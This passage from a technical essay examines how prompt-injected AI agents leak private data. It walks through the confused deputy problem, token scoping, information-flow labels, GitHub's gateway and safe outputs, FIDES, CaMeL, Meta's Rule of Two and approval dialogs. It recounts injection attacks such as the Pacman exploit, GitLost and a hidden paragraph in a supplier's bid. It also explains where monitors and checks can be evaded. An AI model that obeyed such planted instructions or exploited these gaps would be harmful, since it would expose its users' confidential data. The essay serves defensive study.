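Haulos fixed the vulnerability in version 0.24.0 with two changes to the proxy. The proxy now reads the identifiers inside each GraphQL request and rejects any request aimed at a repository outside the token's list. Operators can also list the GraphQL operations they permit, which lets them stop the agent from opening issues anywhere. The identifier check would not protect an operator whose permitted repositories include a public one, because the agent could still leak private code into an issue there. Forbidding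 new issues would prevent that leak, but the agent could no longer report bugs.

Haulos acknowledges that the proxy now contains code written specifically for GitHub, and that each such addition needs maintenance and may introduce bugs. He also suspects that most teams have bigger security gaps than leaks through public issues. That is probably right for a team whose agent still has unrestricted internet access, because an attacker could have the agent send the data to an outside server.

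### The confused deputy

Computer scientists encountered an early form of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was overwritten and lost.

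The compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, but the customer was not. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, and no way to show which one it was using for a given write. He calls such a program a confused deputy.

A hijacked agent is in the same position, as Costello's test on ServiceNow showed. When a service confirms that an agent may write somewhere, it checks the permissions of the agent's user, but not who asked for the write.

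Unlike in Hardy's story, checking the requester's right to write wouldn't be enough to stop the timber theft. The sawmill is allowed to edit its own delivery page, so its request to add text there would pass. But it has no right to read the other bids. The agent reads them with the manager's authority and writes them where the sawmill can see them, so a check would have to connect the read to the write to find anything wrong.

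Tymshare's first repair was a command that let a program choose which authority to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's rights, and an attempt to open the billing file that way would fail. Soon some applications needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen ands and ors. Choosing the right authority would be harder for an agent than for the compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so its programmer could know that the name came from the customer, but the purchasing agent's model receives the sawmill's hidden paragraph mixed with the manager's request.

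Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the system would never check a file name against a licence. Slack's webhook address works much like this, since anyone who holds it can write to one channel without any other credentials.

Capabilities would help the purchasing manager. Before her agent read anything, software could give it references to only the four bids and one new private page. Whatever the hidden paragraph said, the agent could not write to the delivery page. But this would not protect her if she invited the sawmill to the private page a month later. Hardy remarks that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, the webhook that posts bid summaries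 becomes a leak when somebody invites the clerk, even though the agent and its token haven't changed.

### Would narrow tokens and separate accounts be enough?

Many security teams would blame careless setup for all this. They would argue that a hijacker gains very little if each agent has its own account and a token limited to the few things its job requires.

For many agents this is true. A token for one repository would have stopped the Pacman exploit. Airut's token kept the agent out of the organisation's other private repositories, though it didn't control where the agent could post. Notion lets a team restrict an agent further, because a connection with only the insert capability can create pages but can't read existing ones in full. An agent that files website enquiries in a Notion database needs only that capability, and someone who hijacked it would get almost nothing from the workspace.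 On GitHub, write permission always includes read permission, so a token alone can't impose the same limit.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is a good test of the reply because its limits are tight. According to GitHub's documentation on the agent's risks, it can push code to only one branch, a separate line of work within a repository. It can't approve or merge its own pull requests. Only people with write access to the repository can start it, and GitHub never shows the agent comments from anyone else.

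Most of these limits protect the code from unwanted changes. The restriction to one branch doesn't protect secrets in a public repository, where anyone can read every branch. GitHub relies on restricting the agent's internet access to prevent leaks, but that restriction has to allow pull requests, and the credentials stolen in Guan's attack left in one. The rule about comments does more for secrecy because it removes one of the ways an attacker can reach the agent. An issue written by a stranger can still reach the agent if a maintainer assigns it. GitHub now removes hidden text from issues before the agent reads them, but the agent still reads the visible text.

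Narrow tokens also rule out real work. GitHub lists what its fine-grained tokens can't do:

- contribute to a public project of which the user isn't a member;
- work in a repository where the user is an outside collaborator;
- cover more than one organisation.

A volunteer who sends fixes to other people's projects therefore still needs a classic token, which gives access to every private repository in the volunteer's account. GitHub describes these limits as gaps it intends to close. Closing the first would help volunteers, but it would also remove an obstacle that keeps a hijacked agent with a fine-grained token from posting on a stranger's project.

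When a project keeps its code in a private repository and its issues in a separate one, a programmer needs write access to both to close issues by submitting code, and so does an agent doing the same job. If the issues are public, the agent's token allows the same leak as the token of the developer with the published library.

People ask for a wider credential when a narrow one blocks their work. In *Cursor GitHub App Does Not Have Issue View or Create Permissions*, Brian_Heise complained that Cursor's cloud agent couldn't use GitHub issues. A reply said that the app requests broad permissions at installation but gives the agent a narrower token without access to issues. Cursor was considering whether to add the permission or correct its documentation. In Jira, the field for choosing a Slack channel or user doesn't work as expected with webhooks from Slack's newer apps, because each webhook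 is tied to one channel. The workaround on Atlassian's page is to create an app with the chat:write permission, which restores the choice of channel but replaces a credential that could reach one channel with one that can reach many.

Separate accounts have a different drawback, because the number needed grows with the number of outsiders. The furniture maker could give one agent an account that reads the bids and writes only to the comparison page, and another an account that edits the delivery pages but can't see the bids. Neither agent could leak a price to a sawmill on its own. But the delivery agent could still copy one sawmill's dates onto another's page, and preventing that would take a separate account for each of the four sawmills.

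Some messages to one supplier depend on information from another. If the manager wants to tell a sawmill that its date clashes with another supplier's, or that its price is too high to win the order, someone has to read the rival bids and then write to the sawmill. A person would decide how much to reveal. If an agent does it, its account must be able to read the bids and write to the sawmill, and no token on any of the six platforms can let it send "your price is too high" while stopping it from sending the rival prices.

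## Rules that compare what the agent has read with who can read the destination

The workspace provider receives only the agent's request to write to the sawmill, but software that monitors the whole task can also record which bids the agent has read. Before each write, the software can compare what the agent has read with who can read the destination, and refuse the write if it would show anyone data they aren't entitled to see.

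Security researchers call this information flow control. An agent that has read the rival bids can't write to the sawmill's page, however the attacker worded the request, so the software doesn't have to work out whether the agent has been hijacked.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed the simplest rule of this kind after its Pacman exploit. Its software raises an error if two of the agent's GitHub calls in the same session name different repositories. In the Pacman case, the first call names the public game's repository, so the first attempt to open a private README breaks the rule, and the theft ends before the agent has read anything private. The user asked only about the game, so the rule blocks nothing the request needed.

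The rule is easy to set up because the software doesn't need to know which repositories are public. But it also blocks harmless work, such as comparing two public projects, and necessary work, such as checking a bug report on a published library against a private product.

The rule also misses some leaks. It relies on the repository named in each call, so it may not catch a search across all the user's repositories, which may name none. Public repositories can also contain private information. According to the documentation for GitHub's MCP server on pkg.go.dev, only people with a security role can read a repository's security alerts, even if the repository is public. An alert about an exposed credential includes the credential. A hijacked agent with access to the alerts could copy such an alert into a public comment in the same repository without breaking Invariant's rule.

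### Labels, and the rules for reading and writing

A more precise rule must account for where data came from and who can read each destination. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a system in which every piece of data carries two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records which private source the data came from, and public data has no secrecy tags. The integrity label records how much the data can be trusted, so code that a maintainer has accepted has more integrity than a stranger's comment.

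The agent has the same two labels. Its secrecy label lists the private sources whose data it may hold, and its integrity label sets the lowest level of trust it accepts. With S for secrecy and I for integrity, the rules are:

- The agent may read an item if S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent).
- The agent may write to a destination if S(agent) ⊆ S(destination) and I(agent) ⊇ I(destination).

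The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the first set is also in the second, and ⊇ means the reverse. For data theft, the important condition is S(agent) ⊆ S(destination). A public page has no secrecy tags, so only an agent with no secrecy tags can write to it.

The integrity conditions also stop an agent from copying a stranger's text into a place that people and other agents trust, such as the project's main code. There, the text would seem to come from the maintainers.

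The secrecy rules date from the early 1970s, when David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote a mathematical model of access to classified documents. People usually summarise its two main rules as "no read up" (a user can't read a document above their clearance) and "no write down" (a program that has a secret document open can't write to a less secret one).

Bell and LaPadula needed the second rule because cleared staff, though the government trusted them not to publish secrets, might run a program that looked useful but quietly copied secret files somewhere less protected. A hijacked agent does the same thing with its user's access, so the rule applies to it almost unchanged.

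Classification levels run in one order, from unclassified to top secret. Tags suit a company's private projects better, because the projects don't need to be ranked by secrecy.

### A worked example with three repositories

Suppose the developer's company has a public repository called "library" and two private ones, "product" and "payroll". A file from product carries the secrecy tag *product*, and a file from payroll carries *payroll*. The agent starts with an empty secrecy label, written ∅. Each time it reads something, the software adds that item's tags to the label.

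| What the agent has just read | Its secrecy label | Write to library (public) | Write to product | Write to payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | ∅ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A bug report in library | ∅ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Code in product | {product} | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| A file in payroll | {product, payroll} | Refused | Refused | Refused |

If the bug report contains a planted instruction to post private code, the agent may obey it and open the code. The software will then refuse the public comment, because the agent's label contains a tag that the library receiving the comment doesn't have.

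In the last row, the agent can't even write back to payroll, because anything it writes now could contain code from product, and some people with access to payroll may not have access to product. It could write only to a destination with both tags, which only people with access to both repositories could read.

The order of the work matters too. If the agent answers the bug report before opening the private code, the software allows the answer, because the agent has nothing to leak yet.

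### Keeping strangers' text away from the agent

GitHub started with the integrity rules, adding lockdown mode to its MCP server in December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). When a user turns it on, the server shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the project's code. A request to open anyone else's issue or pull request returns an error, and the server removes their comments and reviews from the results. Private repositories are unaffected. Lockdown mode is close to the filter that somebody proposed after the Pacman exploit and that DevClass called crude. It was still in the server in August 2026, when Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) described a hands-on check.

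At the same time, GitHub made its server remove hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and text that GitHub doesn't display. This helps against instructions a maintainer couldn't see, but it wouldn't have stopped GitLost, in which the attack was an ordinary, visible note about a customer meeting.

Agentic Workflows has a more flexible version called integrity filtering. A program called the gateway relays the agent's tool calls, gives each piece of GitHub content one of five integrity levels, and removes anything below the workflow's minimum before the agent receives it. GitHub defines the levels as follows.

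| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Accepted pull requests and code on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Text by contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Text by anyone else |
| Blocked | Text by accounts the team has blocked |

In a public repository, the minimum level is "approved" unless the team changes it. A maintainer can let the agent handle a stranger's issue by adding a designated label, which raises the issue to "approved". GitHub's page doesn't mention lowering the level if the stranger later edits the text. If the issue stays "approved" after an edit, an attacker could submit a harmless issue, wait for the label, and then add instructions for the agent.

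GitHub Next argues that this filter works better than looking for suspicious wording, because attackers can always reword a request. Rewording doesn't make a stranger a member of the project. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account. It also depends on how outsiders' text gets into a repository. If a company automatically copies customers' emails into issues in a private repository, the gateway gives those issues the "approved" level, although strangers wrote the text. GitHub's MCP server has its own, stricter labels, which mark issue text as untrusted even in a private repository.

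Filtering also prevents some agents from doing their jobs. GitHub's documentation says a team can safely turn off lockdown mode for workflows that do jobs such as issue triage, planning and spam detection, provided the workflow has other safety controls. Agents with this kind of job, including the GitLost agent, have to rely on the rules about writing for protection.

### From recording secrecy to refusing writes

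The software that compares labels has to run where a hijacked agent can't change it. GitHub runs the agent and the gateway in separate containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine, according to its post *Under the hood* (2026). GitHub published that post in March, four months before Noma published GitLost, and it also described how a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments.

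However, according to GitHub Next's page in June 2026, the gateway labelled and tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from reaching unauthorised destinations.

The gateway was checking writes by then. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's introductory document from April, describes an "accept" list of secrecy tags for each server through which the agent can write. The gateway refuses a write if the agent's label contains a tag that isn't on the list. But GitHub's software made the accept list from the list of repositories the agent could read. If the agent could read one private repository, the accept list contained that repository's tag. If the reading list was set to "all", the default, the accept list allowed everything. GitHub explains that it derived the list this way to let the corresponding writes go through.

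The check compared what the agent had read with what it was allowed to read, not with who could read the destination. An agent with permission to read testlocal, the private repository in GitLost, could have posted its contents publicly without breaking the rule.

Between May and July, GitHub added the missing comparison. The change log in the May version of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* lists only integrity rules for the gateway's guard policies. The code change of 12 July, which lets teams opt out of the new limits, built on a later version that already contained them.

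### What is on by default

The September 2026 version of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Configuration* describes two protections for workflows in public repositories. When the gateway detects that it is running in a public repository, it limits the agent to reading public repositories, even if the agent's token covers private ones. It also treats the workflow's own repository as a destination with no secrecy tags, so it blocks writes to it if the agent's label contains any tag, whatever the accept list allows.

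| | Workflow in a public repository | Workflow in a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the agent can read | Public ones only | Whatever its token covers |
| Lowest integrity level | Approved | No minimum |
| Writes refused because of secrecy | All, once the agent holds private data | None |

With the first protection on, GitLost would have failed when the agent tried to open testlocal, if the agent could reach GitHub only through the gateway. The test also runs each time the workflow does, so if a company makes a private repository public, the next run gets the stricter limits. Anything the agent wrote there earlier becomes public too.

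A team can turn off the limit on reading by setting `private-to-public-flows` to "allow", or it can exempt particular servers from the gateway's check on writes by listing them. An environment variable can also lift the limit on reading. Because this variable is stored outside the workflow's instructions, someone who reviews only the instructions might miss it.

The teams most likely to choose "allow" are those whose agents need private code to answer public bug reports, and they are exposed to an attack like GitLost. But they now have to choose it explicitly, whereas before, a team could become exposed just by adding a token with wide access.

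The default check looks at the visibility of the workflow's own repository, which may leave a gap when the workflow writes elsewhere. If a team gives a workflow in a private repository the credentials to comment in other repositories, the gateway would presumably apply the looser private rules, even to comments that appear in public. The job that performs the write might have its own check, but the configuration page doesn't describe one.

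The other gap is between private repositories. By default, GitHub limits an agent to its own repository and public ones, so this gap exists only when a team adds a token with wider access. A workflow in the payroll repository could then read the product repository and write what it found into payroll, which the last row of the worked example forbids. This matters most when many people in a company can open one repository and few can open the other.

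The defaults may still change. GitHub (2026) moved Agentic Workflows into public preview in June, and the May specification was still a draft.

### Labels that list the readers

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes confidentiality labels that can list the people allowed to read the data. If data comes from two documents, its label lists only the people who can read both.

In Microsoft's example, an agent answers unread email for a user called Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has this label:

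{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The symbol ∩ stands for the names that appear in both lists. Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, he would be on both lists and the agent could send him the reply without asking. This example involves no attack, but the rule stops a hijacked agent in the same way as a careless one.

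The purchasing manager's agent would get similar protection. Suppose only her staff and the sawmill that submitted a bid can read it. After the agent has read all four bids, only the staff may read what it writes. The sawmill's clerk can open the delivery page, so the software blocks the agent's edit to it.

The software has to find out who can read the destination. Microsoft shows how this could work in Teams, its workplace chat service. Before the agent posts a message, the software fetches the channel's current member list and compares it with the people allowed to read the text. If any member isn't allowed, it asks the user and names the people who would gain access. The same lookup would show that a sawmill's staff had joined a shared channel called "timber-orders".

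The Teams rule has an exception that lets the software send the message without comparing the lists if the agent has read nothing untrusted in the session. The reasoning is that the request must then have come from the user, not an attacker. But a model can put too much in a message by mistake, and Microsoft warns in its post that a model's mistake can do anything an injection can.

Microsoft and GitHub have built an experimental version of these rules into GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. It keeps one label for the whole session and applies rules to some of the tools in GitHub's MCP server. An agent that has read both untrusted and private content can't post publicly, which would have stopped the Pacman exploit. It doesn't yet work with other MCP servers, so it can't check what the agent writes to Notion, Slack or Jira.

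### FIDES and CaMeL

A single label for the whole session would make the purchasing agent much less useful. After reading all four bids, it couldn't update the delivery date on any sawmill's page, even though each sawmill already knows its own date. Two research systems, Microsoft's FIDES and Google's CaMeL, avoid this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the tools.

Microsoft has added the technique to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The software stores the text of each bid in a named variable and gives the main model only the name. When the main model needs a fact from the bid, a second model with no tools extracts it. A paragraph hidden in the bid could make the second model return a wrong date, but that model can't write to any page. The main model can also open the variable and read the text itself, but the main model's label then changes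 as if it had read the bid directly.

FIDES's developers tested it on AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark, and reported that it could complete a broad range of tasks while enforcing its rules. Microsoft's post on bringing the approach to its products gives no test results.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which separates the two models more strictly. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole job. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. The software records where each value in the program came from and who may read it, and it checks those records before each tool call.

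In the timber case, the program would exist before any software opened the bids, so the hidden paragraph couldn't add a step that copied the prices. A delivery date taken from one bid and not combined with data from the others would carry only that bid's label, so the program could write it to that sawmill's page even after reading the other three bids.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack templates matter less here than in tests of models, because CaMeL's security comes from how the program runs, not from its score against particular attacks. The 77% completion rate calls for more caution, because the tasks are short and simulated.

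CaMeL suits jobs that a user can describe in advance. If a maintainer asks an agent to do whatever a bug report requires, the first model can't plan the steps without reading the report. An agent that plans from the report loses CaMeL's protection against instructions planted there.

### How the reported attacks would have fared

The table applies the secrecy rule to five thefts described earlier, assuming that software labels what the agent reads and looks up who can read the destination.

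| Attack | What the agent read | Where it wrote | Would the rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman exploit and GitLost | Private repositories | A public pull request or comment | Yes |
| Costello's ServiceNow test | A ticket closed to the attacker | The attacker's own ticket | Yes |
| Guan's theft of API keys | Credentials on the runner | A public comment or pull request | Only if shell commands carry labels |
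| The sawmill's catalogue trick | Rival bids | A draft open only to staff | No |

Encoding the credentials, as in Guan's attack, can hide them from software that searches for secrets. It doesn't get around this rule, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what the text looks like.

But Guan's agent found the credentials by running shell commands, not through a connector that would have labelled them. If a company treated the output of every shell command as private, the agent could not post a public review after running a single test.

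The rule would catch the catalogue trick only if the draft kept its label after the agent wrote to it and the publishing software checked that label before making the draft public. A label that an agent's software attaches to a tool call doesn't automatically become an access control in Confluence, Notion or Google Docs.

### Services with no labels

Each service needs software to label its data. In GitHub's gateway, a component called a guard does this for GitHub. It can identify, for example, a comment from a collaborator. The code that compares labels doesn't depend on what the tags mean, so GitHub could add Jira or Slack by writing another guard and leave the rest unchanged. GitHub Next describes guards for other services as future work.

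Microsoft offers an experimental gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a developer has to describe the format of its results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a rule for when the agent may use the tool.

Labelling also requires detailed knowledge of the service. According to the documentation of GitHub's MCP server, the labels can differ from what the repository's setting suggests.

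| What the agent reads | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| An issue in a public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| A draft release in a public repository | Private | Trusted |
| The list of collaborators on a public repository | Private | Trusted |
| A file in a public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| A file in a private repository | Private | Trusted |

A developer who labelled everything in a public repository as public would expose its draft releases, which only people with permission to change the code can see.

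MCP lets a server's developer mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as dealing with the outside world. Microsoft suggests that software use these marks to guess a safe label for tools that nobody has labelled, for instance by treating the results of any tool that requires a login as private. This cautious approach would block many harmless writes, because most business tools require a login. It also works only if the developer marks the tools honestly, and the developer of the hostile server in the WhatsApp attack would have had no reason to do so.

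### Labels that only grow

Under the basic rule, the software adds tags to the agent's label and never removes them, because it can't determine which parts of what the agent has read will influence the agent's next sentence.

GitHub's MCP server treats a single result the same way. If an agent searches for issues and finds nine in public repositories and one in a private repository, the server labels the whole result private. According to the documentation, the ten items reach the agent as one block of text, and the agent could copy any part of it anywhere. Labeling each item separately would help only if the software could keep the items apart afterwards. The agent may therefore lose the ability to post publicly because of one search result it never used.

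This is a nuisance for an agent that does one short job, but much worse for one that runs permanently, like OpenClaw. After a week of reading its user's mail and files, such an agent may be able to write to hardly anyone. Starting a new session for each job clears the label, but the agent must also lose what it read. If it saves notes in a file and reads them in the next session, the file has to carry the old label, or a hijacker could use the notes to move data past the check.

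GitHub's gateway can keep separate labels for several agents, so one could read the private code while another, with an empty label, answers the public. But when the public agent needs an answer that depends on the private code, somebody has to decide whether to release that answer.

### Who may release data

In computer science, declassification means deciding to let protected data reach new readers. The manager's message telling the sawmill that its price is too high requires declassification. The message doesn't contain any rival's price, but it depends on all four bids, so even CaMeL's more precise labels would restrict it to the manager's staff.

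GitHub and Microsoft leave the decision to different people. With private-to-public-flows, the team that writes a workflow decides once for every later run, including those in which a stranger has planted instructions. Under Microsoft's Teams rule, the software decides if it has read nothing untrusted. Otherwise, the user decides about each message. The user has more information than the workflow's team does, because the dialog can name the people who would gain access. But support desk staff would have to make this decision many times a day.

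Microsoft also suggests having a second model read the confidential text and return only a value from a fixed set, such as yes or no. A company might decide that telling a sawmill whether its price is the lowest reveals little enough to allow automatically.

A series of such answers can reveal the price, even though each one reveals little. If the lowest rival bid is a whole number of euros below a million, a sawmill can find the exact figure in about 20 answers by repeatedly changing its own bid and asking whether it is now the lowest. Each answer halves the range, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The company would have to limit how often each sawmill could ask.

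## Holding, limiting and approving an agent's writes

Information flow control needs a label on everything an agent reads, and few services supply one. A company can instead use software that holds a write until the agent has finished, restricts its content and destination, or shows it to a person for approval. These controls are easier to add to services such as Jira or Slack than information flow control, but they have to work without information about which private sources went into the text.

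### How GitHub holds a write

Under safe outputs, the design behind the GitLost workflow, the agent never writes to GitHub itself. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the kinds of write a team can permit, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, sets out the checks. A comment goes through these steps:

1. The agent works with a read-only token. To post a comment, it calls a tool that checks the form of the request and adds it to a file.
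2. When the agent has finished, a second job, which also has no write access, runs an AI model that looks through the file for signs of an attack. If the model finds any, the workflow fails and GitHub posts nothing.
3. A third job, which does have write access, counts the requests. By default, a workflow may post one comment.
4. The same job cleans the text. It strips out hidden comments and replaces links to sites that aren't on the workflow's approved list.
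5. It checks the destination. By default, a comment can go only to the issue, pull request or discussion that started the workflow.
6. It posts the comment, with a footer that identifies the workflow.

A hijacked agent can't skip these steps, because it holds no credential that GitHub would accept for a write. Someone who stole the agent's token could only read with it.

The team chooses which kinds of write to permit. If it names none, GitHub still lets the agent open one issue, so a team that wants an agent to publish nothing has to turn this off explicitly. Someone who reads a workflow file that doesn't mention writes could easily assume that the agent can't make any.

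### A comment that passes every check

Suppose the company with the public library and the private product lets its agent read both so that it can answer bug reports properly. The team has to set `private-to-public-flows` to "allow" and turn off strict mode, because GitHub's software rejects that setting in strict mode. A stranger then files a bug report with planted instructions, and the agent copies private code into its reply.

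| Step | What GitHub checks | Result for the private code |
|---|---|---|
| AI check | Planted instructions, leaked credentials, harmful code changes | May pass, since the code contains no credential |
| Number | No more than one comment | Passes |
| Content | Hidden text, links to unapproved sites | Passes, since the text is visible and has no links |
| Destination | The issue that started the workflow | Passes, since the attacker opened that issue |

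The rule about destinations would have kept an agent like Airut's from opening an issue on a third repository. Here, though, the attacker is reading the thread that the agent is supposed to answer, so an agent that follows the rule still sends them the code. The cleaning step normally disables username mentions so that an agent can't pester people, but it exempts the issue's author, so the reply can even notify the attacker.

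Limits on the number of writes prevent spam, one of the dangers GitHub designed them to address, but they do little to limit the amount of stolen data. A single issue can hold 65,000 characters and, by default, ten attached files of up to one megabyte each. The agent can attach a text file from its workspace by giving the file's location, without reading the file into its conversation.

Limiting what the agent could write would have stopped the leak. If the agent's job is to sort bug reports, the team can let it apply labels from a fixed list and nothing else. Three permitted labels allow eight combinations, so the agent can reveal at most three yes-or-no answers about the private code on each issue. A label request can also include a free-text reason, which the team should exclude unless it knows who can read it. But an agent limited to labels can't answer the bug report, and the team gave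 it the private code for that purpose.

GitHub acknowledges that, even after all its checks, text can seem legitimate and stay within the limits but still be wrong for its context. It recommends monitoring and periodic review. To keep private data out of public places, its specification relies mainly on the default limits on what the agent may read and write, which the team in this example has turned off.

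### What the AI check can and can't recognise

The AI check is the only step that evaluates the comment's meaning, so it has the best chance of catching the private code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the checking model receives the workflow's instructions, the requested writes and any proposed code changes. It checks for planted instructions, leaked credentials and malicious code, with a yes or no for each, and one "yes" blocks every write. GitHub also blocks the writes if the check crashes, so an attacker can't get them through by crashing it.

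None of the three questions covers confidential text in general. The model might still flag a page of code from another project, but GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that the model receives only the stored files and has no access to the repositories, so it can't check whether a passage came from a private one.

A team can add its own instructions to the check. An instruction to block any reply that quotes another repository would probably have caught the GitLost comment, because the leaked file began with the private repository's name. An attacker who guessed the instruction could have asked for the file without its heading.

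By default, the checking model is the same one the workflow uses, so wording that misleads the agent may also mislead the check, particularly if the attacker gets the agent to repeat some of it in the comment. A team can make this less likely by choosing a different model for the check.

Research on similar defences gives little reason for confidence in GitHub's check. *The Attacker Moves Second* (discussed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*) tested 12 published defences, several of which were programs that try to recognise injected instructions. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Software that kept adjusting its attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time, and human contestants beat all of them. GitHub's check wasn't among the 12, and it runs alongside other protections, but attackers can also adjust their attacks on it by using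 a copy of the workflow.

### Who fills in the destination

Fixed destinations don't depend on recognising an attack, because the model supplies only the text.

Safe outputs can also write to outside services, with different protection for each. For Linear, a project-tracking tool, the team names one issue in the workflow's settings, and every comment goes to that issue. For Jira, the agent supplies the ticket number itself, and GitHub describes no setting that restricts it to one ticket. A hijacked agent could therefore comment on any ticket that the Jira credential can reach, including one the attacker opened. Since the connection uses Jira's general interface, a comment on a service desk ticket might reach the customer as a reply.

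On GitHub, an agent can comment on a different issue only if the team names that issue or lets the agent choose. Writing to another repository requires a list of permitted repositories. A team can make a general list for all writes and separate lists for particular kinds of write, each of which replaces the general list for that kind. If the general list contains only private repositories but the list for new issues names a public one, the agent can open public issues, and someone who checked only the general list would miss this.

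Like a list of approved email recipients, such a list wouldn't protect the timber agent, because the sawmill's delivery page belongs on it.

### Drafts that outsiders can already read

An email draft stays private until somebody sends it, but not every kind of draft does.

In a public GitHub repository, anyone can read a pull request as soon as it is opened, even though maintainers have to accept it before it changes the project. The Pacman exploit leaked the user's salary through a pull request that nobody had to accept. Reviewing pull requests protects the code from bad changes but doesn't stop the requests themselves from exposing secrets.

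Writes that GitHub is holding may have a similar problem. The requests wait in a file that the workflow stores, and GitHub normally lets any signed-in user who can read a repository download such files. Unless GitHub protects this file in some other way, an attacker might be able to download it from a public repository and read a comment that the AI check blocked. GitHub's specification also warns that an error message can put private data in a public log. Teams can run safe outputs in staged mode, which shows what a workflow would write without writing it, but they should first find out who can see the preview.

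*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents without a clear sense of who could see their work sometimes disclosed sensitive information in files they wrote, or by posting it in the wrong place, such as a public channel on the chat service Discord. The model's private reasoning didn't prevent this. The paper suggests giving agents a private place to think and write, but warns that this may not be enough unless they also know more reliably who can see each channel.

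### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's Agents Rule of Two limits the powers an agent can combine instead of restricting individual writes. An agent may have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating outward. If a job needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

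Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that a spam message has hijacked. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep sensitive data away from it, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. An agent's powers can also change partway through a session. For example, it might research something on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

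The timber agent can't separate the first two properties, because each bid is a confidential document written by a stranger. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's writes, but Meta's phrase "trusted recipients" isn't precise enough for this. The furniture maker trusts the sawmill with delivery dates but not with rival bidders' prices.

Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled an agent "safe" if it could read untrusted content and change things but had no private data. Such an agent can still do damage. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter much, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

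For data theft, that dispute matters less than the rule's treatment of writing as a power that an agent either has or lacks. Read literally, the third property covers every write, yet in Meta's email example, an agent that writes only to trusted recipients counts as lacking the property. Whether a write tool counts therefore depends on who can read the destination, which developers have to work out themselves. The rule still helps identify which agents need this check. An agent that reads both strangers' text and private data, as the support, code review and purchasing agents do, shouldn't write anywhere without some further control.

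### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a single setting that removes some of these powers. It limits web browsing and turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research. Its effect on write actions in connected apps depends on the type of account.

On personal accounts and the business accounts that small firms set up themselves, ChatGPT's lockdown setting blocks write actions that conflict with its protections, according to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* describes it as blocking all write actions. Under OpenAI's description, some writes could still go through, so users who depend on the setting should test the apps they have connected.

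In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off apps automatically. An administrator decides which actions to allow. Following OpenAI's advice on write actions, the furniture maker's administrator would leave page editing off because guests can open some of the pages. The manager could still ask ChatGPT to compare the bids, but she would have to enter the delivery dates herself.

Users who control the setting can turn it off for a single chat. They will probably do so when they need a blocked feature, and that chat may contain the hostile text. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it offers no protection there against the kind of leak that occurs in a build pipeline.

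### What an approval dialog shows

Someone who approves each write can consider things that no list contains. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised, and asks security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. Asking the user is the most direct way to do this.

A person's decision to approve a write depends on how clearly the dialog describes it. The simplest dialog shows the tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the inputs the model filled in. For a page edit, these may include only an identifier for the page. The table shows two ways to ask the purchasing manager about the same edit.

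| | Dialog that displays the tool call | Dialog that names the readers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | update_page | Add text to a page |
| Destination | A string of letters and digits | "Delivery dates", the sawmill's page |
| Who can read it | Not shown | Five colleagues and two people at the sawmill |
| Text | Three prices | Three prices |

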